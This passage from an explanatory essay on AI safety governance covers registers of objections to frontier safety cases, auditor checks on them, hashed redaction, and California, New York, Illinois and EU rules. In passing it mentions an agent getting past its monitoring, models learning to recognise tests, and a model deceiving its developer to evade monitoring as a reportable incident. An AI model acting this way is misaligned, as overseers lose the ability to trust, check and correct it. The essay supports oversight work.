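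When several entries reopen at once, the company has to choose which to investigate first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* offers a score for objections that don't threaten the logic of the argument. With equal weights, the score adds the probability that the objection is right to the confidence gained by refuting it, then divides by the effort required. In the one-week example, this gives 1.38 for the objection about slow detection and 0.85 for the one about pressure on managers. The score does not include how much harm the system could do while the investigation continues. This omission matters more once people are using the system, when an unlikely objection about deaths should come before a likely one about lost work.

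### An auditor's checks

An auditor who did not build the system can learn a lot from the register before judging any objection on its merits. Five quick checks help, although a company that knows about them can manipulate each one.

| Check | What it may reveal | How to game it | How to catch the gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of open objections | Work that nobody is doing | Close old entries and enter them again as new | Count from the day somebody first raised the objection |
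| Share closed by the author of the disputed work | People judging their own replies | Have a teammate sign | Compare who wrote the reply, who signed and who manages both |
| Closures without new evidence | Objections that managers talked away | Attach an irrelevant test report | Ask whether the evidence would have looked different if the objection were right |
| Severe entries without an owner | Dangers that nobody is handling | Lower the severity, or give one person 60 entries | List every downgrade and the number of entries per owner |
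| Empty or nearly empty register | Nobody looked, or people were afraid to write | Add trivial objections | Take known problems from incident logs and see whether anyone had entered them earlier |

Averages are especially easy to manipulate. If a register has ten open objections that are each 200 days old, their average age is 200 days. Adding 40 trivial objections that are five days old lowers the average to 44 days, although nobody has addressed the original ten. An auditor should ask for the age of the oldest severe entries instead of the average age.

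A bad figure may also have an innocent explanation. A company can properly close an objection without new evidence if it narrows a claim, or if the objector misread the safety case. An objection may stay open for a long time because it is hard to resolve. Managers who have to meet a target for these figures will probably close hard objections too early, so the figures are more useful for helping auditors decide what to read than as targets.

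The auditor should then read some closed entries in full, choosing them at random and without notice. If one closure in ten is false, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one false closure. If an entry has no history of replies, the auditor should treat its closure as unproven.

### What to publish and what to withhold

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could review it only because the company had published it, and they think all frontier developers should publish theirs. A public register would let outsiders see which doubts remain and whether the company eventually deals with them. For each severe entry, the company should publish the part of the case that the entry challenges, the date, the status, the reply and whether the objector accepts it. The company can report minor entries as totals.

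Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. A description of how an agent got past its monitoring could help an attacker, and the exact text of a test could end up in training data, where a later model might learn to recognise the test. A company should also protect the identity of an objector who wants to stay anonymous. Avoiding embarrassment is not a good reason to withhold details, and neither is the fact that an objection remains open.

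A serious argument against publishing everything is that employees may write less if they expect journalists or opposing lawyers to quote them, and a short public register could be worse than a full private one. It seems a reasonable compromise to publish a neutral summary of each objection and show the original wording only to auditors and the board.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the state's law on advanced AI, offers a useful model for handling withheld material. A developer may redact the documents the law makes it publish in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has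 the same rule. Neither law applies this rule to objection registers, but a company could adopt it for its own register voluntarily.

The public list would include a numbered line for each withheld objection, with its date, severity, status and the reason for withholding the rest. The company could also publish a hash of the full entry, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one letter is changed. If the company later releases the entry, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has rewritten the text. The company should add a long random string to the text before calculating the hash, so that outsiders cannot test guesses about what the entry contains.

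A hash proves that the company had a particular text on a particular date, but it can't show that the list is complete. To reveal omissions, each objector should receive an entry number when they submit an objection. If that number never appears on the public list, the objector will notice and can tell the auditor.

### What the law requires in December 2026

California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and what would trigger updating the framework. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified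 model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Most events that should reopen a register entry would be far less serious, so a company that reacts only to reportable incidents would miss them.

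The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has similar rules but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. It requires a framework that describes the company's methods "in detail", and it allows 72 hours for most incident reports, starting when the developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe so. Companies that only use or build on other developers' models are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company like the fictional RobotCorp, whose agent runs on Google's model, would therefore have no duties under this law, even though it has its own safety case and objections to that case.

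Illinois goes further and will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party*. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the audits become compulsory only in 2028, which leaves time to train auditors. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the state must identify any federal rules, including rules on audits, that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, so that developers could satisfy the state's requirements by following the federal ones.

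The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it calls for a safety framework, a report on each model and reports of serious incidents. It also comes closest to a rule for reopening objections, because a company has to update its report on a model if something such as a new tool, a new use or an incident materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk.

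California's law does not require developers to record dissent or list unresolved objections. New York's rules on transparency and incident reporting don't either, and the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions no such requirement for Illinois. The EU's code encourages companies to let staff challenge decisions about risk, but it does not seem to require a record of each challenge. The closest requirement is in California's whistleblower rules, which make large developers share anonymous reports of serious danger, and their own responses, with officers and directors every quarter. A doubt about an argument, such as the objection to the coding agent, would probably never reach a board this way.

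A register could still matter in court. California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that publicly denied having any unresolved concerns while its register contained a severe open objection about such a risk would have trouble using that defence. This gives honest companies a reason to keep good records, though it may tempt less honest ones not to keep a register at all.

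A large developer can make the register binding by describing it in its published framework. California could then fine the company up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own procedure. If the company made a material change, such as dropping the register, it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. From 2028, Illinois law would probably require an auditor to check whether the company was keeping the register as promised.
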